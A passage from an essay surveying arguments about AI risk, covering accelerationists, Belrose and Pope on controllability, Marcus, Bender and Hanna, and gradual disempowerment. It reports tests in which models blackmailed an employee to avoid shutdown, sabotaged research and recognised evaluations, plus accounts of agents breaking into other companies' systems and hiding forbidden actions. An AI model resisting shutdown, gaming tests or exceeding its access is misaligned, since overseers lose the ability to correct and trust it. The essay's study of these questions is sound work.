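which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines. If the chance of a fatal error were only one in a million per line, the formula would give the whole proof about one chance in 24 million of being correct. The formula assumes that nobody ever finds and repairs a mistake, whereas an AI with a proof checker can do so again and again.

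LeCun's current position is harder to refute. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models are very good at programming and mathematics but that the physical world is much less predictable than language (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). Nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He wants to build "world models", which would learn how physical objects behave and predict the results of their own actions. The Riemann proof came a month later and doesn't contradict this, because he had already said that language models are very good at mathematics.

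But this version of the claim is also less reassuring. Breaking into computers is mostly programming, and an AI can do it without knowing how to drive. LeCun may be right that language models will never match people at everything, but they could still do great damage with the abilities he agrees they have.

He hopes to keep AI under control with a different design, described in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system would predict the results of possible actions and choose those with the lowest "cost", a number that measures how bad an outcome is. Engineers would fix part of the cost calculation permanently, so the system couldn't learn its way around rules such as not hurting people. This would be an improvement on today's models, whose developers have to train good behaviour into them and hope it lasts. But somebody still has to write down costs that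 cover everything people care about. A planner will choose any action that scores well, including harmful ones its designers forgot to penalise, and a better world model would help it find more of them.

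## Optimists who expect rapid progress and little danger

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that in his early days at Open Philanthropy, staff summarized the ideas they were investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Someone who expects AI to arrive soon, improve fast and change nearly everything still needs a separate reason to think the result will be bad.

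Accelerationists are the clearest example of people who expect rapid progress and little danger. Their movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who at first posted under the name Beff Jezos. Accelerationists want AI to improve as fast as possible, and they trust free markets to guide it better than any regulator could. Their most influential ally is Marc Andreessen, who co-created the first widely used web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Other optimists follow no particular ideology and base their arguments on how engineers train AI.

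### Machines without drives

In June 2023 Andreessen published the essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argues that human intelligence lifted people out of subsistence farming and that AI will give everyone much more intelligence. Shin (2023) described the future Andreessen hopes for as a utopia of shared wealth and super productivity.

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill us a "category error", in a passage quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). He says that evolution made animals fight to survive, but that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

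This argument assumes that a machine could have dangerous aims only if it had something like an animal's instincts. Some people who dislike Andreessen share this assumption. West Coast Stat Views, which is scathing about techno-optimists, traces the fear to science fiction such as "Dial F for Frankenstein", Arthur C. Clarke's 1965 story about a telephone network that becomes conscious. In such stories, any sufficiently complex system suddenly acquires a survival instinct and a wish to dominate.

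But the case for AI risk doesn't need a survival instinct. A system with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic that used a fictional scenario in which an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests learns that an employee is about to shut it down. Some models blackmailed the employee, and they often wrote that a shutdown would end their ability to serve those interests.

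Optimists can answer that the models were acting out a story, and the Anthropic researchers partly agree. They think Claude read the prompt as the start of a drama and drew on what it had learned about AI characters, probably from science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. So the tests don't show that complex machines spontaneously develop a will to live. But habits learned from fiction can also do harm, so it matters how easily developers can train them away.

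### Are models easy to steer?

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think controlling AI is fairly easy. Their late 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* gives Pope's estimate for "pure AI doom" as less than 1%.

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see inside a child's brain, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. AI developers have much better tools. They can read every number inside a model and use a method called gradient descent to calculate how to change each one to make a desired answer more likely, then change them all at once. Developers also control everything the model sees, and they can repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point. Belrose and Pope add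 that a secret plot would be hard to maintain through training, because gradient descent would repurpose the circuits that held it for more useful tasks.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He accepts that developers can see and change all the numbers in a model, but says this doesn't mean they understand them. It might take decades, he says, to find a satisfying explanation for why a model answered "apple" rather than "banana". He also thinks children turn out well mainly because evolution gave them social drives, which nobody knows how to write into a machine. And he expects the most powerful AI to keep learning as it thinks, as people do, so a system that developers tested on Monday would be slightly different by Tuesday.

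Belrose replied in the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of Byrnes's essay. She denied that her argument works only for language models. She argued that if a system keeps learning, developers can let it learn during the tests and watch what happens.

Samuel Marks, who later worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, raised a harder objection. He agreed that developers have all these advantages, but worried that people reward answers that look good to them. Once a model does work that its supervisors can't check, some bad answers will look good, and better tools would then only make the model better at pleasing its supervisors.

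The Anthropic experiments test the optimists' claim fairly directly. The researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training, then measured how often in fictional dilemmas it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. The table shows the average rate across the three tests.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas (30 million tokens) | 15% |
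| Similar examples in which the AI also gives ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of the examples with reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises *people* about their own dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The advice conversations are good evidence for Belrose and Pope's view. The AI only talks to a person in these conversations, but training on them changed how the model behaved when it acted alone with access to a company's email. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later rounds of training.

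But "easy" seems too strong. Thousands of examples of exactly the right behaviour hardly helped, and the advice worked only after Claude rewrote the answers. Kutasov and colleagues found this out by trial and error, and they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Training on close copies of the tests improved the test scores but not the results of broader audits. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a perfect score of zero on some alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

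Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic seven months later. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has also shifted from trying to fully understand how models work to research that could help with safety within 18 months. This fits Byrnes's point that having access to a model's numbers doesn't mean understanding them.

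The two reports from Anthropic are compatible because one describes a well-studied fault that researchers eventually learned to correct, while the other describes what usually happens across many faults. Together they suggest that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet predict when it will.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger takes a similar view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would want after long reflection, he thought he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future models. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that gives a reason for such worry. According to the statement, current methods depend on people supervising the AI,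 and people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are.

Belrose and Pope answer that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks this works if each generation shares our aims and passes them on. It may fail if people have only prevented each generation from doing damage, because the AI might do its safety work badly once nobody could check it. Greenblatt also imagines that the job might take the equivalent of 300 of the best safety researchers working for 500 years. Another commenter pointed out that AI would also speed up work on more dangerous AI, so safety researchers might be no further ahead.

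The optimists have some early evidence. Anthropic set AI agents to work on ten kinds of alignment failure and called the results "early positive signals". But it did not test whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training.

### Can anyone test a prediction of doom?

Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize object to the way pessimists argue. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current training methods will give AI alien motives. The founders say that a theory of how training shapes motives should predict something about the models we already have, because otherwise nobody can test it. They don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof.

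Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence in an online appendix. Models have blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming, flattered their users and praised Hitler. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that humans do all of these things, so the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that we can learn little from a chatbot's friendliness, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everybody, which is possible, but which they would want some specific evidence to believe.

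The Mechanize founders also reject the comparison between AI training and evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that a trained AI's motives will be just as hard to foresee. The founders answer that evolution can change only genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life, while gradient descent changes the whole network. They think upbringing is a better comparison, because a child will probably condemn lending money at interest if everyone around the child does.

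Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum found weaknesses in both replies. One pointed out that developers choose a fairly simple scoring rule and let an algorithm set the network's connections, which gives them less control than the essay implies. Another said that motives needn't be alien to be dangerous, because a superintelligent person with ordinary human selfishness would be frightening enough. The founders answer this worry in the essay by saying that very bad behaviour is rare in both people and chatbots. They add that because Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, the two should also accept superintelligent AI if it is morally similar to us.

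The two sides have said something about which evidence they would accept.

| Who | What would count | What they discount |
|---|---|---|
| The concerned group in the 2023 forecasting study | A theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it accepted | Economic growth of 4% a year |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Strange or harmful behaviour by models | Friendly behaviour, since developers trained models to show it |
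| Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu | Research on existing models that reveals alien motives | Parables, and misbehaviour that humans also show |
| Belrose | A specific reason why an AI that keeps learning would lose its good behaviour faster than its abilities, without anyone noticing in tests | General differences between brains and language models |

The charge of unfalsifiability applies to the optimists too. Almost anything a model does after training on human writing will resemble something a human has done, so "human drives" can explain nearly any misbehaviour. Someone who believes developers will always fix faults can treat each new failure as one they haven't fixed yet. Andreessen's claim is the hardest to test, because if an AI resisted a shutdown, he could still say it didn't *want* anything, since it wasn't alive.

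Successes with weak systems are only weak evidence for optimism, partly because optimists and pessimists expect similar things from those systems. To use invented numbers, suppose an optimistic theory gives a 95% chance that developers will fix the next serious fault, and a pessimistic theory gives 90%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of optimism by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Ten successes in a row multiply them by only about 1.7, and a single failure halves them.

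OpenAI's models became far more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which is real but weak evidence for optimism. Both theories are slow to test, which is a fairer description than unfalsifiable. The Mechanize founders are right that Yudkowsky and Soares are much more confident than this kind of evidence allows. But a prediction that is hard to test may still be true, and the easiest way to test whether a superintelligence would kill us is to build one and risk that it does.

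### What delay costs

Some optimists think caution is dangerous. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and he called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His argument assumes that AI would save many people who would otherwise die, and that a delay wouldn't make AI much safer.

Forecasters expect large benefits from rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave of the LEAP survey, in which panellists predicted what would follow from slow or rapid progress by 2030. The survey ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.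 American life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress.

Experts also expect rapid progress to raise growth in advanced economies from about 2% a year recently to 5% in 2050, while growth in poorer countries would stay close to 6%. The experts predict that by 2030 the average American chatbot user would want $1,500 to give up AI for a month, up from $450 in 2026. Yet hardly anyone expects people to feel much better about their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI improves.

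These forecasts are conditional, so we can't infer from them how many lives AI itself would save. Many panellists doubted that new treatments would make the main difference in the near term, because deaths from these diseases result largely from poverty and poor health care. But if AI did account for the whole gap of 1.15 million deaths a year in 2050, delaying each year's benefit by one year would mean about 1.15 million more deaths by 2050.

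That is a terrible cost, but it has to be set against the risk to everybody else. With 8.2 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than

1.15 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.014%,

or about one chance in 7,000. Even if Belrose and Pope are right that the risk is about 1%, a delay that removed a tenth of it would save about 8 million lives on average.

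The argument for speed is much stronger if AI could do far more than cure three diseases. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. If AI could prevent nearly all of these deaths, including those from old age, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to be worth it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% would favour the delay only if it removed most of that risk. This calculation counts only people alive now. Counting future generations too would favour caution, since extinction would prevent them from living.

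Optimists can also say that delay achieves little because engineers learn about faults by releasing models and watching what goes wrong. This is partly true, but the Anthropic researchers learned a lot from an older model while newer ones were already available. A waiting period like the one Dario Amodei proposes would give people more time for such work before the next model arrived.

Benefits and danger can rise together because both depend on what AI can do. A system that knows enough biology to help end malaria may also be able to help someone make a new disease. In the previous LEAP survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress. An expert who accepts the 10% estimate can still expect Americans to live to 95, because a 10% chance of catastrophe doesn't have to change a median forecast much.

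The forecasts also allow a rough comparison of the benefits and the danger. If rapid progress prevented 1.15 million deaths every year from 2050 to 2100, it would save about 58 million people. An increase of eight percentage points in the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies would mean about 66 million more deaths on average. Both figures leave out a great deal, including every other disease and the possibility that a catastrophe kills far more than a tenth. But they show why someone could be excited by rapid progress and also want to make it safer before going ahead.

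### Optimists who want a brake

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, agrees with these optimists that technology has done far more good than harm and that even a decade of delay can do great harm. But in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he treats AI as an exception because it could become a new kind of mind that overtakes ours. He has put the chance of doom at about 10%.

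Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive" but also for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software, so that they arrive before the most dangerous uses of AI. In January 2025 he added that governments should make people legally liable for harm done by AI and, if that wasn't enough, should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. To make this possible, large AI computers might contain chips that stop working unless international bodies approve them every week.

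*AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast from Andreessen's firm a16z, describes his view that open markets, rather than regulation, should shape AI. He fears that safety rules will hand control of AI to a few protected companies, a charge David Sacks has also made. Buterin worries about concentrated power too, but he thinks companies or armies racing to build superintelligence could concentrate power even without regulation. He doesn't expect the market to develop defences first, since attackers and defenders can both be paying customers.

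Accelerationists also disagree about what they are accelerating towards. Andreessen expects people to stay in charge of their machines. Some would accept human extinction if AI were the next step in evolution, though Byrnes thinks there are "mercifully few" of them. Buterin wants humans to keep control and hopes brain-computer interfaces could eventually let them keep up with AI.

Buterin's plan depends on defences improving quickly enough. Byrnes expects there to be both well-supervised AI systems and some that have escaped control and are seeking power. He thinks reasonable people can disagree about which would win, but he leans towards pessimism. If hospitals and governments adopt new defences as slowly as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to adopt AI, Buterin may need to use his brake sooner than he would like.

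## Sceptics who doubt the hype and still expect harm

Vitalik Buterin wants governments to be able to slow AI down because he expects it to become extremely powerful. Some of AI's harshest critics want this too, although they think the technology is much weaker than its makers say. Overhyped AI can be dangerous if people believe the hype, just as a drug that doesn't work can kill a patient whose doctor prescribes it in place of one that does.

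### How a system that doesn't work does harm

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that most people who write about the dangers of AI take for granted that it works. Ethics guidelines cover whether a system is fair or explainable, but seldom whether it can do its job. Raji and colleagues picked out 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. In each case, a supposedly intelligent or data-driven product had failed and someone had reported harm.

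Some of these products attempted the impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had design faults, or broke down when conditions changed. Sellers had often promised too much as well, which Raji and colleagues say can create "unearned trust". An organisation then gives the system a job it can't do, and its staff stop checking the results or never could check them. The errors affect people who had no say in buying the system.

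One of their cases began in 2014, when BBC journalists found that international students in Britain were having other people take their English exams. The company that ran the exams used voice recognition to look for impostors. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, so it cleared only about 3%. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, started cancelling visas even though it couldn't check the results itself and at first didn't ask an expert to.

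Experts later disagreed about the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If these estimates are for the share of "invalid" verdicts that were wrong, the system falsely accused between 340 and 10,000 test-takers. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, though only some by disproving the accusation. The word "invalid" presented a disputed estimate as a finding, and that overclaim was enough to cause this harm even if nobody lied about the software.

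Something similar nearly happened with much higher stakes in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept and board the ship, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026) in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. But the report was false, and its producers had used AI to help make it. Officials discovered the error only shortly before the operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

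The AI couldn't safely fill its role here, because an armed operation came to depend on a report it had helped to write. The report spread widely before anyone caught the mistake. The ship's crew would have suffered first, then anyone caught up in a fight between two nuclear powers. Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* warned that such mishaps could lead to "catastrophic miscalculations".

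It was a near miss, though, and people did check in the end. False intelligence is also much older than AI, as the hunt for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction showed in 2003. AI probably increases the number of plausible reports an army can produce without giving it more people to check them.

A better system doesn't necessarily solve this problem. The table uses invented numbers for two systems that each make 10,000 decisions, and assumes that staff notice the mistake in 90% of the wrong decisions they check.

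| | Wrong decisions | Share that staff check | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that reach people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor system that staff distrust | 1,000 | All | 900 | 100 |
| Better system that staff trust | 200 | One in ten | 18 | 182 |

The better system makes a fifth as many mistakes but does nearly twice as much harm. The damage depends on how far people's trust exceeds the system's reliability. Marketing can widen that gap, but so can real progress, if people stop checking after a long run of good answers.

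The harm from faulty systems is often terrible for the people affected, but it usually has limits. In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. But a faulty benefits system doesn't copy itself to other computers or resist being turned off. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks by experts' concern for the next five years, but only 20th by severity. If AI is overhyped, a takeover is less likely, but injustice and accidents may be more likely.

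### Marcus: low doom, high dystopia

Gary Marcus fears harm worse than a wrongly cancelled visa but short of the end of the world. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote in September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. When Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, Marcus replied that Cooper didn't need to worry about that.

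Marcus says that to cause extinction, machines would first have to try to take over, which he doesn't expect soon. They would also need to be superintelligent, which they aren't yet, and people would have to fail to unplug them. Even then, somebody has to explain how the machines would kill everyone, and he has never seen anyone who fears extinction do this well. Humans are resilient, genetically diverse and spread across the planet, and he thinks that in a war with machines we would fight back and survive, though we might suffer casualties.

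This is a reasonable argument against extinction within five years, but a much weaker one against a permanent loss of control. Wolves survive on several continents, but people largely decide where wolves can live. Paul Christiano's definition of takeover requires only that AI systems make the decisions and nobody can stop them, and humans living in every climate wouldn't prevent that.

Marcus thinks AI is oversold, but he wants a pause, as do many people who think it is about to surpass us. He thinks today's danger comes from unreliability. Language models work with probabilities, so they are often spectacularly right and then wrong in ways nobody can predict. He contrasts them with older kinds of AI, such as route planners, which have never hacked a website without being told to. He wants developers to pause what he calls "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that we can't trust or align, until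 they can make it trustworthy. In October he said that AI would cost lives and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough, according to Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*.

His preferred remedy is AI that follows instructions consistently, with determinism as "the central mission". Deterministic software is easier to test and repair, but it can still be consistently wrong, and somebody has to test it. In 2011 Idaho built a formula to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and used the rest. When people appealed against sudden cuts, the officials who reviewed the appeals said they had no authority or expertise to question the result.

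"Unreliable" also covers both systems that can't do what we ask and systems that skilfully do something we didn't want. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were the second kind. Greater capability tends to fix the first problem but can make the second worse, so Marcus's position partly overlaps with that of the people he calls doomers.

He does accept some of what they say. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as disagreeing with Coxon "around timing" but finding Coxon's account of the companies plausible. Josh Marshall, who wrote the article, thought estimates of the chance of extinction were mostly made up. But he also warned left-leaning critics against automatically dismissing the warnings as propaganda, since developers are building systems that do things nobody intended.

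### Bender and Hanna: no such thing as AI

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, reject more of the claims made about the technology, and in their 2025 book *The AI Con* they object even to its name. Bender said on a podcast covered by GeekWire that calling a product "artificial intelligence" sells it as more than it is, and that a system that transcribes recordings would sound less impressive if it were described as just that. They suggest thinking of an image generator as a "synthetic media extruding machine".

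Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come one day, an expectation that Bender and Hanna regard as part of the con. They call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin", since both believe that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, September 2026) repeats this passage from the book, along with its judgement that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even "nonexistent".

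They still worry about the industry. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, they say that people who care about humanity's future should be pressing governments to cut carbon emissions, but that the industry is instead rushing to build ever-larger models that need more energy. Harm of this kind doesn't depend on whether the product works, because a data centre uses about as much electricity to produce a wrong answer as a right one.

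### What the results of 2026 overtook

*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, and some of it is now out of date. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 on 372 open mathematical problems. By OpenAI's count, its model fully solved 63% of them and solved special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean that a computer can check. The apparent solutions include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

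Calling the machine an extruder doesn't explain how it produced so many new computer-verified proofs. Someone can still argue that it doesn't understand them, but that claim is about the nature of understanding and has little bearing on what the machine can do.

"Nonexistent" was also out of date when Bender and colleagues repeated it, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. They recommended an essay by Eryk Salvaggio that disputes whether OpenAI's models "escaped containment". The agents did break into other companies' computers without being asked to, though the phrase may well make software sound like a prisoner. The break-ins are evidence for one part of the doomers' story. The evidence that AI will kill everyone is still indirect, and can still defensibly be called "thin".

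Part of Raji and colleagues' paper is also out of date. In 2022 it called the fear of losing control of an intelligent agent "extremely premature", and nobody could fairly say that now. But its main argument doesn't depend on AI in general being weak, because a hospital can buy a useless diagnostic tool even when a different system can prove a famous theorem.

Events have also weakened some of Marcus's claims about capability. At the World Science Festival he said that making models larger wasn't enough, and that most of the recent progress had come from the ordinary software around them (the harness). The mathematical results are some evidence against this view. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. But OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the proofs,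 so outsiders can't tell how much the model contributed. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained about this secrecy and left open whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever trick that wouldn't work outside mathematics.

His point about reliability has held up better. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and even by the company's own count, the model fully solved only roughly 6% of them. That rate is impressive for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and they can check the proofs and discard the failures. But it would be far too low for a system that approves prescriptions, where a mistake may go unnoticed until someone gets ill.

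### Losing control without a sudden jump

Faulty software harms people in large numbers, but it is harder to see how slow and uneven progress could threaten everyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer an explanation that requires no sudden leap and no plot by the machines. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
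2. People influence them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The damage spreads, since companies with economic power can use it to change laws and public opinion, and so gain more power.
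6. Eventually people can't command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to stay alive.

Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their labour. Pay for work makes up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments depend on people in a similar way. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens than one that relied on taxing their wages.

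Each decision to hand work to AI could be sensible. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers outcompetes one that waits for a manager, and firms that refuse may go bankrupt. So Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to make every AI system obey its owner, because an obedient system will also carry out a decision to replace people.

People might not feel poor as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose human income starts as the whole economy and grows by 2% a year, while the economy, run increasingly by and for machines, grows by 10%. After 30 years people are 1.8 times as rich, but the economy is 17.4 times as large, so their income is only about a tenth of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines outbid people for land and energy, and basic goods become unaffordable.

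The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks real societies wouldn't accept this so passively. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises such scenarios for technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. He points out that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse. Historically, people have also organised, gone on strike, voted and fought, and some of this has counteracted the harm. American voters' support for limits on data centres in November 2026 is a small example.

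Kulveit and colleagues anticipated that people would notice. They reply that each defence depends on another part of society that is also weakening. Citizens who want to protect their jobs by law, for example, would face companies with ever more influence over lawmakers. This shows that resistance could fail, but it gives no reason to think it will fail everywhere, and one large country that kept people in charge would considerably complicate their account.

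The link between labour and political power is also weaker than the argument requires. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which takes few people to extract, and it is still a healthy democracy. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, and people elsewhere might protect theirs before AI takes over the work. But Norway still relies on human police, soldiers and tax inspectors, and no country has tried doing without them.

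Gradual disempowerment is therefore a good reply to people who think that slow progress must be safe. It is a much weaker reply to Bender and Hanna, because it assumes that machines will eventually do nearly all mental work better than we can. It fits the forecasts of the LEAP panel, whose median expert still saw a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) assumes less about future AI, arguing that the harm AI already does to society and politics could make other existential dangers worse even if nobody builds AGI. However, it doesn't estimate how much worse, and it presents its analysis as only a first step.

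### When the hype itself is dangerous

If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Jedlička applies this old sociological observation to AI. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect a technological breakthrough. On his account, some of the worst disruption could come before the breakthrough, or without it.

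Exaggerated expectations of AI can cause harm by driving a race. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped to start the American programme in the Second World War, though Germany never came close to building one. With AI, each side may think its rival is two years from superintelligence and cut its own safety testing to save time. Each will then take the other's hurry as confirmation. The untested systems could do damage even if neither side is close to superintelligence. Marcus quotes Derek Thompson's warning that companies building something dangerous because they think China will build it anyway had better be really sure that it will.

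Militaries can make the same mistake. An officer who believes that AI is about to surpass human analysts has less reason to delay an operation while people check the AI's work. The officer may also fear that an enemy that trusts AI more will act first. The false report about the Chinese ship came from a military that was expanding its plans for AI.

Exaggerated expectations can also cause a financial crash. In Prof G Media's *AI Is Dumber Than Investors Think*, Marcus worries that the economy has gone "all-in" on a technology he considers inherently unreliable. If he is right, pension funds could lose heavily and workers outside the AI industry could lose their jobs, as happens in most crashes. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 doesn't show whether he is right, since investors were mainly worried about politics and financing. Although a crash would do a lot of economic harm, it would also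 slow AI development, which might reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible harm they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. If medical schools had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, patients would now be waiting longer for scans.

Sceptics can use all this to explain why hype worries them, but it isn't evidence that the hype is false, because a race towards a real breakthrough would look much the same from inside. Most forecasters of the past two years also underestimated AI. Waiting for certainty before preparing is risky too, and Marcus avoids that risk by asking for a pause however the forecasts turn out.

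### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Bender and colleagues recommend to anxious readers, told *Wired* that the doom talk is "meant to distract us". Marcus similarly complains that whenever doomers warn that AI will kill us all, investors give AI companies billions more, and that the past decade of such talk has made these companies richer and more powerful.

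*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into parts. One is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT impressed people, leading investors to buy into AI and others to worry about where it was heading. It also questions whether more investment must mean less attention to present harms, since companies have commercial reasons to care about faults that damage their brands.

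In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether these warnings distract ordinary people. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different risks. If the critics were right, those who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about problems such as bias and misinformation.

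The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants worried more about present harms than about the end of humanity. Hoes had no obvious motive to favour people who worry about existential risk. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her post announcing the results, in which she called existential risk "sci-fi doom".

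This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, because the sample is large and the three experiments agree. But reading a few headlines is a mild treatment compared with years of news coverage. Survey respondents also face no trade-off, since they can say they are very worried about both extinction and biased software.

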